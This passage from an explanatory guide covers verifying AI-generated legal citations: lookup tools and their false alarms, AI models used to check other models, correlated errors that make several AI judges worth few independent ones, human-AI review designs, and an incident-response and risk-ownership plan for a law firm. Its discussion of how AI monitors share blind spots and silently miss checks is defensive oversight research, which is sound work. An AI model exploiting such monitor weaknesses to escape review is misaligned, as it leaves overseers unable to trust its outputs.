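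In the cases where it missed the error, the checker also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. Some students may have mistaken this for the error and stopped looking, so missing an error without raising a false alarm might do less damage. Still, the share of errors the students caught fell from 50.9% to 22.2%. If the share of misdescriptions caught by the law firm's reader fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 60% to about 26%, and about 19 wrong citations would remain.

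A careful reader who opened every case would have missed only about ten even without the lookup, because anyone who tries to open a nonexistent case finds out that it doesn't exist. A checker can therefore leave a firm worse off if it replaces careful reading. Most firms don't have such a reader, and for them the lookup is a large improvement.

Lyell and colleagues' results suggest the same about checkers generally. If the students' behaviour stayed the same, a checker that flagged more than about 41% of errors would reduce the number missed overall. That calculation ignores the errors caused by false alarms. When the checker wrongly warned about a safe medicine, students left it out in 64.3% of cases.

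A firm can reduce overtrust in a citation checker by making the checker's messages more exact. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a tool that marks a citation in green as valid once it has found the case. A message such as "This case exists. Nobody has checked that it supports your point" would be harder to misread. After introducing the tool, the firm should also plant citations that misdescribe the cases they cite, to see whether readers have become less careful.

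### False alarms

LawNext's reviewer found that the tool caught the invented citations but also rejected some that the reviewer knew to be valid. Some of these valid citations had only a Westlaw identifier and got the same "not found" message as the invented ones. The tool rejected others because the brief abbreviated the parties' names.

Gaps in the database can produce many false alarms. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) examined 27,949 citations from US federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022. The free database lacked 2,854 of them, about 10%. At that rate, the firm's lookup would flag about 400 genuine cases a year along with the 39 invented ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false.

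Those flags are still worth investigating. If checking each one in a paid database takes five minutes, the firm spends about 37 hours, or less than an hour for each invented case it finds. But a lawyer who has cleared twenty false alarms in a row may dismiss the next flag without looking. It would help to separate citations that the database used for flagging probably wouldn't contain, such as those with only a Westlaw identifier, from those it should contain.

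### AI systems that check other AI systems

A lookup can't determine whether a case supports an argument, so developers use language models for that. Georgia Tech's announcement *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source tool that checks whether each cited case is real and whether it supports the text. It takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement reports a test on 26 court filings but not how many errors the tool caught.

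Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on real legal citations, some deliberately altered. When the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the right topic. Some of the pages labeled wrong may have supported the text, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

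Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but flagged 34.9% of correct citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and flagged 4.1%. If the law firm's 24 remaining misdescriptions were as hard to detect as Verma's wrong pages, GPT-4o would catch about six more of them than Claude Opus 4.6 but would also raise about 1,200 more false alarms. Newer models may offer a better tradeoff, but a firm needs both a tool's catch rate and its false alarm rate to judge that.

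Search tools help models catch citation errors. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 58.2% of planted errors unaided and 84.4% when it could search legal databases and the web. Only 40.8% of its flags were correct, even though about a quarter of the citations in the dataset were wrong. In ordinary work, where errors are rarer, a larger share of its flags would be false.

More than a third of the misses Liu and colleagues examined occurred because the system reached its 30-step limit before verifying the citation. A tool that reports only the problems it finds would make those citations look as if they had passed. The tool should separately list the citations it didn't finish checking.

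Using several AI checkers adds less protection than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with models that judged which of two responses was better. They estimated how many independent judges a group is worth with this formula:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently and one if they always err together. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only about 1.4.

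Those three models were each right 91% to 93% of the time on this test. If their errors were independent, a second model would be wrong about 8% of the time when the first was wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong about 60% of the time. Agreement between two of them is therefore weak evidence that both are right. Adding weaker models made the group's errors more independent, but the three leading models alone still had the most accurate majority vote.

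*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge were often wrong in the same places. Its data couldn't establish whether this came from shared training, unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters. If some of the human labels were wrong, part of the apparent overlap would not be AI error.

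If the law firm's model misreads an opinion while drafting, another model reading the same opinion may confirm the mistake. A third model would probably add less protection than a citator or a lawyer who knows the field.

AI checkers can still be better than people at some checks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 research papers, and the AI reviewers were competitive with the top-rated human ones. But the AI reviewers' comments overlapped with each other far more than the human reviewers' did. People can also work well with a fallible checker. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who fail to respond to a lawsuit, reviewers followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

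Accuracy also depends on which outputs the checker sends to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), an AI fact-checker and human raters judged 1,918 sentences from AI responses. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority view was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

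Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters could see the search results and quotations the AI had found but not its verdict. Showing them the verdict and the AI's confidence led to overreliance. A citation checker could show a lawyer the relevant passage instead of the word "supported". The advantage may not last, because the evidence stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

Sending people only the cases the AI is unsure about leaves its confident mistakes unreviewed. By Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI would have been wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person saw. Someone should also check a random sample of the cases the AI is confident about.

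### Responding when a wrong output gets through

Each of these controls can miss errors, so a firm needs a plan for correcting them later. Suppose someone at Maria's firm discovers in the spring that the seven-year retention period was wrong.

1. **Contain the harm.** The firm should stop the shredder and suspend the policy before anyone works out whose mistake it was. It should also save the assistant's logs, which the system may delete automatically. If an attacker could be involved, it should cut off the assistant's access to the suspect document or inbox.

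2. **Find every other output of the same origin.** If the model invented the regulation, its other legal answers are suspect. If it relied on an outdated document, so is every answer that used that document, including answers to other staff. The cause is often unclear at first, so the search should start wide. It depends on records of each question, answer, model version and source, which the firm has to start keeping before anything goes wrong. If there are too many answers to read, it can check a random sample, but 60 answers without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of about 5%.

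3. **Correct the substance.** Deleting the false citation would leave the seven-year period in force, much as the corrected *Leiske* brief kept its false descriptions. The firm has to establish the right period, tell everyone who used the wrong one, and ask suppliers for copies of the lost contracts.

4. **Report without blame.** The lawyers in *Mata* made things worse by defending the invented cases, and employees who expect punishment also have a reason to hide mistakes. A firm can promise not to punish an honest error that someone reports promptly, while still punishing concealment.

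5. **Update the threat model.** The firm should add the path that the error took and the reason why each check along it failed. Once it has changed the controls, it should put the original wrong answer through the process again, with the shredder disconnected. If the answer still gets through, the firm hasn't fixed the problem.

### Who should own the risk

Courts usually hold the person who signs a document responsible for it. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a US federal appeals court will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by disregarding the affected issue, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or imposing financial penalties.

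That gives signers a reason to check, but an employee who signs usually can't change the deadline, the permissions or the choice of tool. The employer controls all of these and benefits from the time that AI saves, so it should own the risk by default, through a named manager with the authority to stop the process. At Maria's firm, that manager could be the head of purchasing for payments and the head of records for shredding. The security team can advise both, but it shouldn't have to accept a risk for a department it doesn't run.

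The vendor should be responsible for what only it can know or fix. It should state which checks its product performs and publish error rates for different tasks. It should also warn customers before it changes the model, because a newer model isn't always more reliable at a particular task. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. But a vendor can't manage the whole risk, because it doesn't know whether a customer will use an answer to reword an email or to schedule shredding.

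Maria's responsibility is narrower. She should do the checks that the firm has given her the time and tools for, and report any error she finds, including her own. If the firm assigns her a five-minute check but no time to do it, the manager who owns the process has accepted the risk that errors will get through, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

People who represent themselves in court have no employer to fill this role. The appeals court's rule applies to them too, although Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 for a query. In Canada, where a free public database covers all the country's courts, one tribunal could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". A US court could reduce the burden by looking up the citations when someone files a document and letting them correct or explain any it can't find before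 a judge reads the filing.
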